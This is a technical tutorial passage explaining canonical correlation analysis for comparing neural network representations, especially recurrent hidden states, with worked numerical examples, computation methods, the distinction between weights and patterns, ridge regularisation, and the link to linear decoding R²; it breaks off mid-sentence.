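# Canonical correlation analysis as a measure of what one neural representation linearly encodes about another, with its interpretation for recurrent networks

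## What is being compared, and what does "linearly encodes" mean?

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a statistical method for relating two sets of measurements made on the same examples. It finds a weighted sum of each set so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs of sums in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Psychologists can use it to find out what two personality tests have in common. In the study of neural networks, one set is usually the activity inside a network. The other is something the researcher suspects this activity reflects, such as the words the network has just read, the activity of a second network, or recordings from a brain.

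### Recurrent networks and hidden states

A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers from each step to the next. That vector is the hidden state. If $x_t$ is the input at step $t$ and $h_t$ is the hidden state after it, the network applies one rule over and over:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Training sets the weights inside $f$. After training, $f$ stays fixed, and only $h_t$ changes as the sequence runs. Each entry of $h_t$ is the activation of one unit. Since $h_{t-1}$ depends on $x_{t-1}$ and $h_{t-2}$, and so on back to the start, $h_t$ can carry information about every earlier input, but does not necessarily do so.

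The maze-solving agent in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) is a typical example. At each step, the agent receives only the 3×3 patch of maze around it. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common choice of $f$, combines that patch with the previous hidden state. Its "reset gate" and "update gate" control how much of the old state it keeps and how much it replaces with a newly computed candidate. The agent then draws its move from a probability distribution that depends on the new state. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) describes a similar agent on 10×10 mazes. Whenever the agent reaches the goal, the experiment returns it to the start without resetting its hidden state, and training rewards only a short final run. The agent can therefore carry information about the maze from earlier runs into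 the final one only through $h_t$, so $h_t$ is the natural place to look for that information.

An embedding is also a vector, but it represents an object, such as a word, an input, or a path through a maze. Language models, for example, have a table with one vector per word, and words with similar uses tend to have similar vectors.

### Pairing the rows

To compare the two, we run the network over a long sequence and record the hidden state at each step as a row of a matrix H. With $n$ steps and $p$ units, H has $n$ rows and $p$ columns. We then choose an embedding with $q$ entries for each step and stack these embeddings into a matrix E with $n$ rows and $q$ columns. The widths $p$ and $q$ may differ, but row $t$ of H and row $t$ of E must correspond to the same step. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) describes such a matrix by its columns. It defines a unit as the list of its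 responses over the whole dataset, and a layer as the subspace that those lists span.

Nothing in the mathematics dictates what goes into row $t$ of E. The researcher chooses, and the choice fixes the question.

| Row $t$ of H | Row $t$ of E | Question |
|---|---|---|
| State after word $t$ | Embedding of word $t$ | Does the state hold the current input? |
| State after word $t$ | Embedding of word $t-5$ | Does the state still hold an input from five steps ago? |
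| State after word $t$ | A second network's state after word $t$ | Do the two networks hold common content? |
| State of a half-trained network | State of the same network after training, on the same input | Has the representation settled? |
| Agent's state at step $t$ | A description of the path it takes afterwards | Does the state anticipate behaviour? |

A network can score high on one of these and near zero on another, so "the CCA similarity of the hidden state" means little unless we know what the hidden state is being compared with. Raghu and colleagues, for example, compared the layers of an image classifier with its raw score for a single class, such as fire trucks, to see how early in the network information about that class appears.

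Recurrent networks have two kinds of time. Their weights change over training time, and their state changes over sequence time while the weights stay fixed. Google Research's *How Can Neural Network Similarity Help Us Understand Training and Generalization?* (2018) identifies this as an extra difficulty in comparing them. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) studied both kinds of time in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*. For sequence time, they cut a text into blocks of 20 tokens (words or similar units), collected the states at each position in the block into a separate matrix, and compared each matrix with the one for the last position. Matching rows hold states of the same network a few tokens apart, so the comparison tests whether one linear map carries the earlier states to the later ones.

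### From variance to R²

A small example helps explain the statistical terms. Suppose one unit in a maze agent has activations 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 over five steps, while the agent's distance from the goal is 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5. Both lists have a mean of 3.

Variance is the average squared deviation from the mean. It is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/5 = 2 for the activations and also 2 for the distances. Covariance is the average product of the paired deviations, here (2 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 4)/5 = 1.6. It is positive because the two lists tend to be above or below their means together. Its size depends on the units, so measuring the distances in centimetres instead of metres would make it a hundred times larger. Correlation removes this dependence by dividing the covariance by both standard deviations, which are the square roots of the variances. This gives 1.6/(√2 × √2) = 0.8. Correlation always lies between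 −1 and 1. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, chose correlation to compare units in different networks because it ignores the scale of the activations.

Linear regression finds the weights and the constant that predict a target with the smallest total squared error. In the example, the best line is distance = 0.6 + 0.8 × activation. Its squared errors add up to 3.6, while the squared deviations of the distances from their mean add up to 10. R², the share of the target's variance that the regression explains, is therefore 1 − 3.6/10 = 0.64. With a single predictor, R² always equals the square of the correlation, here 0.8². With many units, the regression gives each unit its own weight and adds the results. Adding units never lowers R² on the rows used for fitting, even if the units are useless. On fresh rows it can lower R², which falls below zero when the predictions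 are worse than guessing the mean.

A linear probe is a linear regression or classifier trained to predict a chosen variable from a network's activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the setup formally. An original model $f$, trained on its own task, produces an internal representation $f_l(x)$ of an input $x$. A separate probe $g$ is then trained to map $f_l(x)$ to a property $z$, while $f$ is left unchanged. In an early example that Belinkov cites, Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) classified the hidden states of a recurrent translation system by grammatical properties.

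*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) reports a clean example in which GRU agents exchange messages. Each agent has a private state with three possible values, which it receives as input only at step 0. A linear probe on the hidden state recovers the agent's own value with accuracy 1.000 at every step from 0 to 9, across ten training runs. A probe for the *other* agent's value starts at 0.334, which is chance for three options, and reaches 0.999 by step 2, after two rounds of messages. Both probes use the same hidden states and differ only in the variable they predict. At step 0, no decoder could have predicted the other agent's value better than chance, because no information about it had arrived yet.

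### Three senses of "encodes"

H linearly encodes E to degree R² if a weight matrix $W$ and a constant vector $b$, fitted on some of the rows, give predictions $\hat e_t = W h_t + b$ that reach that R² on rows left out of the fitting. For an embedding with several entries, the pooled figure is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert e_t - \hat e_t\rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert e_t - \bar e\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar e$ is the mean embedding over those rows. The definition has a direction. If E is a single number that equals one of H's hundred units, H linearly encodes E perfectly, while E recovers only a small part of H. The pooled figure also hides detail: an R² of 0.5 could mean that half of the directions in E come through perfectly and the rest not at all, or that every direction comes through by half. One attraction of CCA is that it returns a whole list of correlations, which tells these cases apart.

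The claim that H *contains information about* E is weaker than the claim that H linearly encodes E. The usual measure of information is mutual information, which Li and colleagues describe as how much one learns about one variable by knowing the value of another. Suppose a unit takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and the target is the square of that value. The unit determines the target completely, yet their correlation and the R² of a linear regression on the unit are both zero. Mutual information is poorly suited to comparing representations, though, because no invertible transformation changes it, however complicated. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) rejects it for this purpose and adds that two representations computed from the same input can never share more information with each other than either shares with the input. A recurrent network that sends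 every input history to a different state retains all the information in that history, whether or not the network has been trained. Training might change the form in which the state represents that information, and a linear criterion is one way to assess that form.

Belinkov reports an argument by Pimentel and colleagues that anyone who wants to know what information a model has should use the most powerful probe available, not just a linear one. That seems right for measuring information, but linear decoding measures what a simple next step could pick up. Morcos and colleagues give a reason to care about this: a network typically applies a linear map plus a constant to a representation before doing anything else with it.

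Saying that the network *uses* E is a causal claim, which a probe's success doesn't establish. Imagine a state with two units, where the first drives the output and the second has no influence on the output or on any later state. If the second unit happens to track E, a probe will find E with an R² of 1, even though deleting that unit would change nothing the network does. Belinkov describes an experiment in which something similar happened. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task, yet probes could still learn to predict it from the models' representations. To find out whether a network uses E, a researcher has to change the part of the state that carries E and see whether the behaviour changes with it. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) makes the related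 point that centred kernel alignment (CKA) and other popular similarity scores concern linear readout and were never meant to show that two systems share a mechanism.

If a network's state linearly encodes E, it contains information about E, but the network may not use that information. Any information about E that the network does use must be in its state, but it need not be linearly encoded, since the network can extract E by non-linear steps.

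### Why linear combinations, and not single units

The order of units in a layer is arbitrary, because shuffling the units and rearranging their connecting weights to match leaves the network's computation unchanged. The simpler approach of matching a single unit in H to a given column of E, or to a given unit in another network, therefore can't rely on position. Li and colleagues tested whether reordering units is enough to align networks. They trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights and ended within 0.2 percentage points of one another in accuracy, then searched for the best partner in one network for each unit in another. In the first layer, 17% of units had no partner with a correlation above 0.5, and this rose to 92% by the fourth layer.

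Two networks can carry the same content even if no unit in one closely matches a unit in the other. Let one network have two uncorrelated units, $a$ and $b$, with equal variance, and let another have units $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$. No unit in either network correlates above 0.71 with a unit in the other, but a linear map converts one pair exactly into the other. If a network spreads $a$ evenly over 100 uncorrelated units of equal variance, the best single match drops to 0.1, but $a$ is still fully recoverable. Evidence suggests that trained networks spread their content this way, at least to some extent. In one 512-unit layer, Raghu and colleagues found that keeping 25 well-chosen directions preserved nearly all of the classifier's accuracy, while keeping 100 individual units preserved less than keeping the first 20 of those directions.

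However, linear combinations of one network's units do not always predict another network's units well. Li and colleagues fitted linear maps between networks and found that the maps predicted well in the first two layers, where each target unit required only a few units, but poorly in deeper layers, which the researchers could not explain. Matching single columns is even harder to justify for word embeddings, because there is no reason for a given column of E to correspond to any particular unit of H.

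### A short history

Harold Hotelling introduced CCA in 1936, although Camille Jordan had published the underlying mathematics in 1875 as a theory of angles between subspaces. In an influential 2015 study, *A neural network that finds a naturalistic solution*, Sussillo, Churchland and colleagues trained recurrent networks to reproduce the muscle activity of reaching monkeys, then used CCA to compare the networks' units with neurons recorded from the monkeys' motor cortex. The networks were not trained to match the neurons. *Embodied sensorimotor control* distinguishes this approach, task-driven modelling, from fitting a network directly to neural recordings. For one monkey, the first ten canonical correlations averaged 0.74 for a network whose training favoured simple dynamics. Four alternatives scored between 0.49 and 0.59, including an untrained random network, an early sign that CCA scores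 can be high even without training. Raghu and colleagues applied CCA to the layers of deep networks in 2017, and Morcos and colleagues applied it to recurrent language models a year later. Other measures followed, and the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) treats CCA as one family among several. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey and Lipshutz (2024) showed that CCA and CKA both measure how well the best linear readouts from two representations agree, on average, over a range of decoding tasks.

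## How does canonical correlation analysis find the shared directions?

Linear algebra gives the most strongly correlated pairs of weighted sums directly, even though there are infinitely many ways to weight the units of H and the entries of E.

### The quantity to maximise

First we subtract its mean from every column of H and E. This changes no correlation and simplifies the formulas. With $n$ rows, the covariances are then

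$$\Sigma_{HH} = \tfrac{1}{n}H^\top H, \qquad \Sigma_{EE} = \tfrac{1}{n}E^\top E, \qquad \Sigma_{HE} = \tfrac{1}{n}H^\top E$$

The diagonal entries of $\Sigma_{HH}$ are the variances of the units, and the off-diagonal entries are the covariances between units. $\Sigma_{HE}$ contains the covariance of each unit with each embedding entry, with one row per unit and one column per embedding entry.

Let $\mathbf{a}$ be a vector of $p$ weights for the units and $\mathbf{b}$ a vector of $q$ weights for the embedding entries. The weighted sums $H\mathbf{a}$ and $E\mathbf{b}$ each have one value per row, and their correlation is

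$$\rho(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}^\top \Sigma_{HE}\,\mathbf{b}}{\sqrt{\mathbf{a}^\top \Sigma_{HH}\,\mathbf{a}}\;\sqrt{\mathbf{b}^\top \Sigma_{EE}\,\mathbf{b}}}$$

Doubling all the weights in $\mathbf{a}$ doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so we can choose the scale, and we usually set it so that both sums have a variance of 1. The sums that maximise the ratio are the first pair of canonical variates, and their correlation is the first canonical correlation, $\rho_1$. Each later pair maximises the same ratio among sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones. There are min($p$, $q$) pairs in total, as many as the narrower matrix has columns.

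### Whitening and the singular value decomposition

The denominator makes this awkward. Units have different variances and correlate with one another, so changing one weight affects the variance of the whole sum. Whitening removes this problem by multiplying the data by $\Sigma_{HH}^{-1/2}$, which rotates the data onto uncorrelated axes, divides each axis by its standard deviation, and rotates back. The whitened matrix $H\Sigma_{HH}^{-1/2}$ has the identity as its covariance matrix, so any weight vector of length 1 gives a sum with variance 1.

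To use this, we write $\mathbf{a} = \Sigma_{HH}^{-1/2}\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{b} = \Sigma_{EE}^{-1/2}\mathbf{v}$, where $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ have length 1. The denominator becomes 1, and what remains is

$$\rho = \mathbf{u}^\top K\,\mathbf{v}, \qquad K = \Sigma_{HH}^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{HE}\,\Sigma_{EE}^{-1/2}$$

$K$ holds the correlations between the whitened units and the whitened embedding entries. The singular value decomposition (SVD) factors any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along each axis and another rotation, where either rotation may include a reflection. Here it gives $K = UDV^\top$, where the diagonal of $D$ contains the stretches, called singular values, $\rho_1 \ge \rho_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$.

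These singular values are the canonical correlations. To see why, let $x = U^\top\mathbf{u}$ and $y = V^\top\mathbf{v}$, which also have length 1. Then

$$\mathbf{u}^\top K\,\mathbf{v} = \sum_i \rho_i x_i y_i \;\le\; \rho_1 \sum_i |x_i y_i| \;\le\; \rho_1$$

where the last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The sum reaches $\rho_1$ when $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are the first columns of $U$ and $V$. Two variates of H are uncorrelated exactly when their vectors $\mathbf{u}$ are perpendicular, so the second pair must have $x_1 = y_1 = 0$. The best it can do is $\rho_2$, and the same argument gives the rest. Converting back, the weights for the $i$-th pair are $\mathbf{a}_i = \Sigma_{HH}^{-1/2}\mathbf{u}_i$ and $\mathbf{b}_i = \Sigma_{EE}^{-1/2}\mathbf{v}_i$. Morcos and colleagues use this same change of basis to compare the layers of neural networks.

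Some formulations of CCA solve for the first $k$ pairs at once. *SCoCCA* (2026), which uses CCA to split multi-modal representations into concepts, maximises the sum of the $k$ correlations, subject to the variates on each side being uncorrelated and having variance 1. Applying the same rotation to both sets of $k$ variates doesn't change this sum, so maximising it determines the matching $k$-dimensional spaces but not the individual pairs, which the SVD identifies.

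Hotelling's original method was different. As Uurtio, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Canonical Correlation Methods*, explain, he reduced the problem to an eigenvalue equation:

$$\Sigma_{EE}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{EH}\,\Sigma_{HH}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{HE}\,\mathbf{b} = \rho^2\,\mathbf{b}$$

Here $\Sigma_{EH}$ is the transpose of $\Sigma_{HE}$. The equation gives the same correlations without matrix square roots, which makes it convenient for calculations by hand.

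### An example with two signals

Let $a$ and $b$, in plain type, be two independent signals with variance 1. Suppose a network has two units and the embedding has two entries:

$$H = (10a,\; b + \varepsilon), \qquad E = (a + \delta,\; b)$$

The noise terms $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ have variances 1 and 0.5625 and are independent of everything else. The network therefore represents $a$ cleanly and at a large scale, but $b$ with as much noise as signal. In the embedding, the noisy variable is $a$ instead.

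The covariances follow directly:

$$\Sigma_{HH} = \begin{pmatrix}100 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \quad \Sigma_{EE} = \begin{pmatrix}1.5625 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \quad \Sigma_{HE} = \begin{pmatrix}10 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Whitening divides each column by its standard deviation, so

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} \frac{10}{10 \times 1.25} & 0\\ 0 & \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\times 1}\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.8 & 0\\ 0 & 0.707\end{pmatrix}$$

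$K$ is already diagonal, so $\rho_1 = 0.8$ and $\rho_2 = 0.707$. The first variate of H is $a$, with weights (0.1, 0), and the second is $(b+\varepsilon)/\sqrt{2}$, with weights (0, 0.707). The squared correlations, 0.64 and 0.5, are the R² values for predicting each variate from its partner.

### Angles between subspaces

CCA can also be described geometrically, in a space with one axis for each of the $n$ rows. Each column of H is an arrow from the origin, and the weighted sums of these columns form a subspace with up to $p$ dimensions. The weighted sums of E's columns form another. For centred columns, the correlation between two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, so the first canonical pair consists of the two arrows, one in each subspace, with the smallest angle between them. The next pair has the smallest angle among arrows perpendicular to the first pair. In the two-signal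 example, the angles are 36.9° and 45°.

Two pages of an open book, treated as planes, show the idea in three dimensions. They share the spine, so the first angle is 0 and the first correlation is 1. The second angle is the angle between the pages. Any two planes through the same point in three-dimensional space share a line, whatever they represent. For the same reason, CCA on too few rows returns high correlations between unrelated matrices.

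Björck and Golub (1973), in *Numerical Methods for Computing Angles Between Linear Subspaces*, show that the directions need not be unique, even though the angles always are. If $\rho_2$ and $\rho_3$ are equal, applying any rotation to the second and third variates on both sides leaves the correlations unchanged. If they are only close, sampling noise can mix the variates. A simulation by Uurtio and colleagues appears to show this. They generated 60 rows of data in which each of three columns on one side was a noisy copy of a different column on the other, with one sign reversed. The canonical correlations were 0.99, 0.94 and 0.92, close to the strengths of the three links. The first pair of variates isolated a single link, but on the four-column side the second pair had a weight of −0.83 on one column and −0.41 on each of two others. Variates with nearly equal correlations are therefore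 safer to interpret as a group.

### Computing it

Calculating the covariance matrices first, as in the derivation, can lose information. Suppose two units are identical except for a difference one billionth the size of their activations. Double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so the recorded activations still contain the difference. But its variance is $10^{-18}$ of the units' variance, so it is lost to rounding in $\Sigma_{HH}$. Björck and Golub avoid this by applying the QR decomposition directly to the data matrices. This writes a matrix as $QR$, where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular and have length 1, and $R$ is upper triangular (zero below the diagonal).

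1. Check that row $t$ of H and row $t$ of E belong to the same step, then subtract the mean of every column.
2. Compute $H = Q_H R_H$ and $E = Q_E R_E$. If some columns may be redundant, let the routine reorder them so that the redundant ones come last, and drop those whose diagonal entry in $R$ is below a small threshold.
3. Multiply to get the matrix $Q_H^\top Q_E$.
4. Take its SVD, $Q_H^\top Q_E = YCZ^\top$. The diagonal of $C$ is the canonical spectrum.
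5. Compute the weights as $\sqrt{n}\,R_H^{-1}Y$ and $\sqrt{n}\,R_E^{-1}Z$, and undo any reordering of the columns. The factor $\sqrt{n}$ gives the variates variance 1.

The method gives the same correlations as whitening because $Q_H$ is a whitened version of H, apart from a rotation and an overall scale. The reordering and threshold in step 2 follow *Computing principal angles between two subspaces* (2025), a recipe for Intel's mathematical software library. For correlations very close to 1, Björck and Golub compute the sines of the angles instead of their cosines, because the cosine barely changes near an angle of zero.

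### What survives a change of coordinates

Let $M$ be any invertible $p \times p$ matrix, and let $H' = HM$, possibly with a constant added to each column. **The canonical correlations of H′ with E are the same as those of H with E.**

Centring removes the constants. Every weighted sum of the old units is then also a weighted sum of the new ones, because $H\mathbf{a} = H'(M^{-1}\mathbf{a})$, and the reverse holds because $H'\mathbf{a}' = H(M\mathbf{a}')$. The two matrices therefore have the same set of weighted sums. Each $\rho_i$ depends only on correlations between sums in this set and weighted sums of the columns of $E$, so replacing $H$ with $H'$ changes none of them. The same argument applies to $E$. Geometrically, $M$ changes the arrows that span the subspace but not the subspace itself.

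We can check this by mixing the two units of the example. Let the new units be

$$h'_1 = 10a + b + \varepsilon, \qquad h'_2 = 10a$$

Now the units correlate strongly with each other, and the covariances are

$$\Sigma_{HH} = \begin{pmatrix}102 & 100\\ 100 & 100\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_{HE} = \begin{pmatrix}10 & 1\\ 10 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

With these, the matrix in Hotelling's eigenvalue equation is diagonal, with entries 0.64 and 0.5. Their square roots are again 0.8 and 0.707. Searching single units would have nearly missed the second signal, because neither new unit's correlation with $b$ exceeds 0.099.

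*Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds* (Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, 2026) treats invariance to rotations as a basic requirement for any measure of similarity between representations. CCA meets this requirement and is also invariant when $M$ stretches some directions a thousandfold and shrinks others.

CCA discards scale and variance. In the original example, the unit $10a$ accounts for 100 of the 102 units of variance in H. If we replace it with $0.01a$, it accounts for about 0.005% of the variance, yet $\rho_1$ is still 0.8. A canonical correlation therefore does not measure how much of the network's activity its variate makes up. Sometimes that is reasonable, because the next layer could amplify a faint signal with a large weight. But it also means that a faint direction that happens to match E counts as much as one that accounts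 for most of the hidden state's variance.

The invariance can also help in judging published results. Lewis, Gregor and Santos-Villalobos (2026), in *Representation Selection via Cross-Model Agreement using Canonical Correlation Analysis*, applied CCA to pairs of image-recognition networks and trained a linear classifier on the variates. For the smallest network, with 192 dimensions, accuracy rose from 34.2% to 44.7%, 44.8% and 44.8% with three different partners, which they attribute to structure passed on from the larger network. But 192 variates of a 192-dimensional representation are normally an invertible linear map of it, so a linear classifier could have used the same content in the original representation. Whitening probably made the classifier easier to train, which would explain why the three accuracies are almost identical.

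The results with fewer dimensions are better evidence that the shared directions matter. A 768-dimensional network scored 73.1% with only the 384 directions that CCA found by pairing it with a smaller network, compared with 74.7% when CCA kept all 768.

### Weights and patterns

The weight vector $\mathbf{a}_i$ tells us how to read the $i$-th variate out of the hidden state. It's tempting to take the units with the largest weights as the ones that carry the variate, but this can be badly wrong. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish the weights, which they call a filter, from the pattern, which shows how strongly the extracted signal appears in each channel. For CCA, where the variates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, their conversion formula reduces to

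$$\text{pattern}_i = \Sigma_{HH}\,\mathbf{a}_i$$

Each entry of the pattern is the covariance between one unit and the variate. Dividing it by the unit's standard deviation gives the correlation between the two, which Uurtio and colleagues call a structure correlation.

The mixed version of the example shows how far apart weights and patterns can be:

| Variate | Unit | Weight | Pattern | Correlation with variate |
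|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: $a$ | $h'_1 = 10a + b + \varepsilon$ | 0 | 10 | 0.990 |
| First: $a$ | $h'_2 = 10a$ | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Second: $(b+\varepsilon)/\sqrt{2}$ | $h'_1 = 10a + b + \varepsilon$ | 0.707 | 1.414 | 0.140 |
| Second: $(b+\varepsilon)/\sqrt{2}$ | $h'_2 = 10a$ | −0.707 | 0 | 0 |

The second variate gives $h'_2$ as large a weight as $h'_1$, although $h'_2$ does not contain $b$. This is because recovering $b$ requires subtracting $10a$ from $h'_1$, and $h'_2$ supplies the $10a$. Conversely, the first variate gives $h'_1$ zero weight, although almost all of its variance comes from $a$, because $h'_2$ already provides a cleaner copy of $a$.

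Haufe and colleagues give an example in which a channel that is useless on its own gets the larger weight. Two classes differ only in their average value on the first channel, and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, which raises the correlation with the class label from 0.83 to 0.92. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) makes the general point that the weight vector has to be perpendicular to the distracting signal it cancels, so that signal largely determines the vector's direction.

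Weights and patterns show the same units as important only if the units are uncorrelated, as in the unmixed example. Even in that example, the sizes differ, since the unit $10a$ has a weight of 0.1 and a pattern entry of 10. Units in a recurrent network are probably correlated, because they usually feed into one another at every step.

*Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) recommends a more cautious course, which is to interpret how well a linear model predicts and leave its weights alone. Patterns are a reasonable alternative if the question is where in the network a variate appears. They rebuild the covariance between the two matrices exactly, as *Regularised Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024) shows:

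$$\Sigma_{HE} = \sum_i \rho_i\,(\Sigma_{HH}\,\mathbf{a}_i)(\Sigma_{EE}\,\mathbf{b}_i)^\top$$

In the unmixed example, the first term contributes 0.8 × 10 × 1.25 = 10, which is the covariance of $10a$ with $a + \delta$. A pattern is only a list of covariances, so a unit can have a large entry because it responds to something that merely accompanies the variate in the data. Haufe and colleagues warn that a pattern can be no better than the decomposition that produced it.

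The distinction between filters and patterns also matters for interventions. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) applies it to neural networks, where a linear probe is a filter. The difference between a network's average activations with and without a concept is a pattern, because it shows how the activations move when the concept changes. In the paper's experiments on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, results improved steadily as the chosen direction moved from the filter towards the pattern. This suggests using $\mathbf{a}_i$ to read a variate from the hidden state, and trying $\Sigma_{HH}\mathbf{a}_i$ first when changing it.

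### When the covariance matrix has no inverse

Whitening divides by the standard deviation of every direction, so it fails if some weighted sum of the units never varies. This happens if a unit is constant, if one unit is an exact weighted sum of others, or if the data has no more rows than units. If a direction varies only slightly, whitening is still possible but magnifies any noise in that direction.

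Ridge-regularised CCA, which Uurtio and colleagues trace to Vinod (1976), adds a positive constant to the diagonal of each covariance matrix before inverting it:

$$\Sigma_{HH} \to \Sigma_{HH} + c_H I, \qquad \Sigma_{EE} \to \Sigma_{EE} + c_E I$$

Along an uncorrelated axis with variance $\lambda$, whitening now divides by $\sqrt{\lambda + c_H}$ instead of $\sqrt{\lambda}$. This hardly affects axes with variance far above $c_H$, but it shrinks those with variance far below $c_H$ towards zero. SVCCA, introduced by Raghu and colleagues, instead removes the low-variance directions entirely before applying CCA.

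Setting $c_H = 1$ and $c_E = 0$ in the unmixed example changes the singular values from 0.8 and 0.707 to 0.796 and 0.577. The second falls more because its unit has a variance of only 2. The variates change only in scale, so they still correlate at 0.8 and 0.707. The singular values of ridge CCA are therefore penalised scores, and we have to compute any correlation we report from the variates, preferably on held-out rows.

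The ridge also makes the result depend partly on the units' scale, which ordinary CCA ignores. If the first unit were $0.1a$ instead of $10a$, its singular value would drop from 0.796 to 0.08, and its pair would move from first place to second. With a fixed constant, ridge CCA gives the same result when the units are rotated but not when they are stretched, so it matters whether we standardise them beforehand.

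Uurtio and colleagues choose the constants by cross-validation. They split the rows into several parts, fit the weights on all but one, measure the correlation on the part left out, and repeat this for each part and each candidate value. In a simulation with 60 rows and 70 columns on one side, where ordinary CCA has no unique solution, they repeated five-part cross-validation 50 times, and a constant of 0.09 gave the highest correlation on the rows left out.

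Ridge CCA still finds only linear relations. Kernel CCA can find nonlinear ones by applying CCA to nonlinear functions of the two sets of measurements, and deep CCA learns those functions with neural networks.

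## What does each correlation say about what can be decoded?

If a canonical correlation is 0.8, the best linear map from H recovers 64% of the variance of E's variate in that pair. The same holds when we predict H's variate from E. But most decoding questions concern targets that are not variates, and for those we also need the other canonical correlations.

### The square of a correlation is an R²

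Let $u_i = H\mathbf{a}_i$ and $v_i = E\mathbf{b}_i$ be the $i$-th variates of H and E. Each $u_i$ has correlation $\rho_i$ with its partner $v_i$ and is uncorrelated with every other variate on either side. If H is wider than E, the SVD also gives extra $u$'s that are uncorrelated with everything in E, for a total of $p$. Every weighted sum of H's units is then a weighted sum of $u_1, \dots, u_p$, so predicting from these variates is the same as predicting from H.

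When the predictors are uncorrelated and have variance 1, linear regression gives each of them a weight equal to its covariance with the target. For the target $v_i$, that weight is $\rho_i$ for $u_i$ and zero for all the others:

$$\hat v_i = \rho_i\,u_i$$

This prediction has variance $\rho_i^2$ and the target has variance 1, so $R^2 = \rho_i^2$. If E has only one column, there is only one canonical pair, and $\rho_1^2$ is the $R^2$ of an ordinary linear probe for that column.

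These identities hold on the rows used to find the directions, but R² is usually lower on fresh rows.

### Targets that are not variates

A researcher usually wants to decode something like the agent's distance from the goal, which is unlikely to coincide with a variate. Suppose the target $z$ is some weighted sum of E's columns. We can then write it, apart from a constant, as

$$z = \sum_i c_i v_i, \qquad c_i = \mathrm{cov}(z, v_i)$$

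Regression predicts each term separately, so the best prediction from H is $\sum_i c_i\rho_i u_i$. The variance of this prediction is $\sum_i c_i^2\rho_i^2$, and that of the target is $\sum_i c_i^2$. Therefore

$$R^2 = \frac{\sum_i c_i^2\,\rho_i^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}$$

This is a weighted average of the squared correlations, where each weight is the share of the target's variance that lies along that variate. Suppose the canonical spectrum is 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1:

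| Target | R² from H |
|---|---|
| $v_1$ | 0.81 |
| $v_1 + v_2 + v_3$ | 0.30 |
| $v_1 + 2v_2 + 2v_3$ | 0.13 |
| $v_3$ | 0.01 |

A top correlation of 0.9 means that no target in E can have an R² above 0.81. It doesn't determine the R² of a target that lies in the directions with low correlations.

If the target is a single entry of the embedding, $c_i$ is the corresponding entry of the pattern $\Sigma_{EE}\mathbf{b}_i$. The patterns and the canonical correlations give the R² for every entry of E without further regressions.

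Canonical correlations can also fall off steeply in real data. In *Using Composition Operators to Linearize LLM Semantic Transformations*, Chowdhury, Chen and Edelman (2026) measured how well a prompt's embedding predicts the embedding of its response. They took 220 prompts for each of three tasks, with responses from humans and from four small language models. They reduced each set of embeddings to its 25 directions of greatest variance and applied CCA to samples of 200 prompt–response pairs.

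| Task | Largest correlation | Mean squared correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Brainstorming | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Creative writing | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| Randomly paired prompts and responses | 0.64 | 0.13 |

The largest correlation differs little across the three tasks. In creative writing, the most predictable feature of the response has an R² of about 0.92, but a feature with random weights on the variates would average only 0.53. Some of that 0.53 comes from the small sample, since random pairing gives 0.13. Chowdhury and colleagues interpret the drop from summarisation to creative writing as a sign that more open-ended tasks are harder to approximate with a linear map.

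The rule also has a geometric version. Each feature of the response splits into a part that the map recovers from the prompt's features and a part that it loses. For a canonical variate, the lengths of these parts are the cosine and sine of the canonical angle. At 36.9°, for example, the cosine is 0.8 and the sine is 0.6, so the map recovers 0.8² = 64% of the variance and loses the other 36%.

### Predicting E from H, and H from E

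CCA gives the same correlations whichever matrix comes first, but the pooled R² for a whole matrix depends on the direction. The two-signal example had

$$H = (10a,\; b+\varepsilon), \qquad E = (a+\delta,\; b)$$

with squared correlations of 0.64 and 0.5. In this example each column is a variate apart from its scale, so we can add up the variance that regression recovers:

| Prediction | Total variance | Recovered variance | Pooled R² |
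|---|---|---|---|
| H from E | 100 + 2 = 102 | 64 + 1 = 65 | 0.64 |
| E from H | 1.5625 + 1 = 2.5625 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.59 |

Both figures are averages of 0.64 and 0.5, with different weights. Almost all of H's variance lies along the first variate, so the first figure is close to 0.64. In E, the two variates have similar shares. In general,

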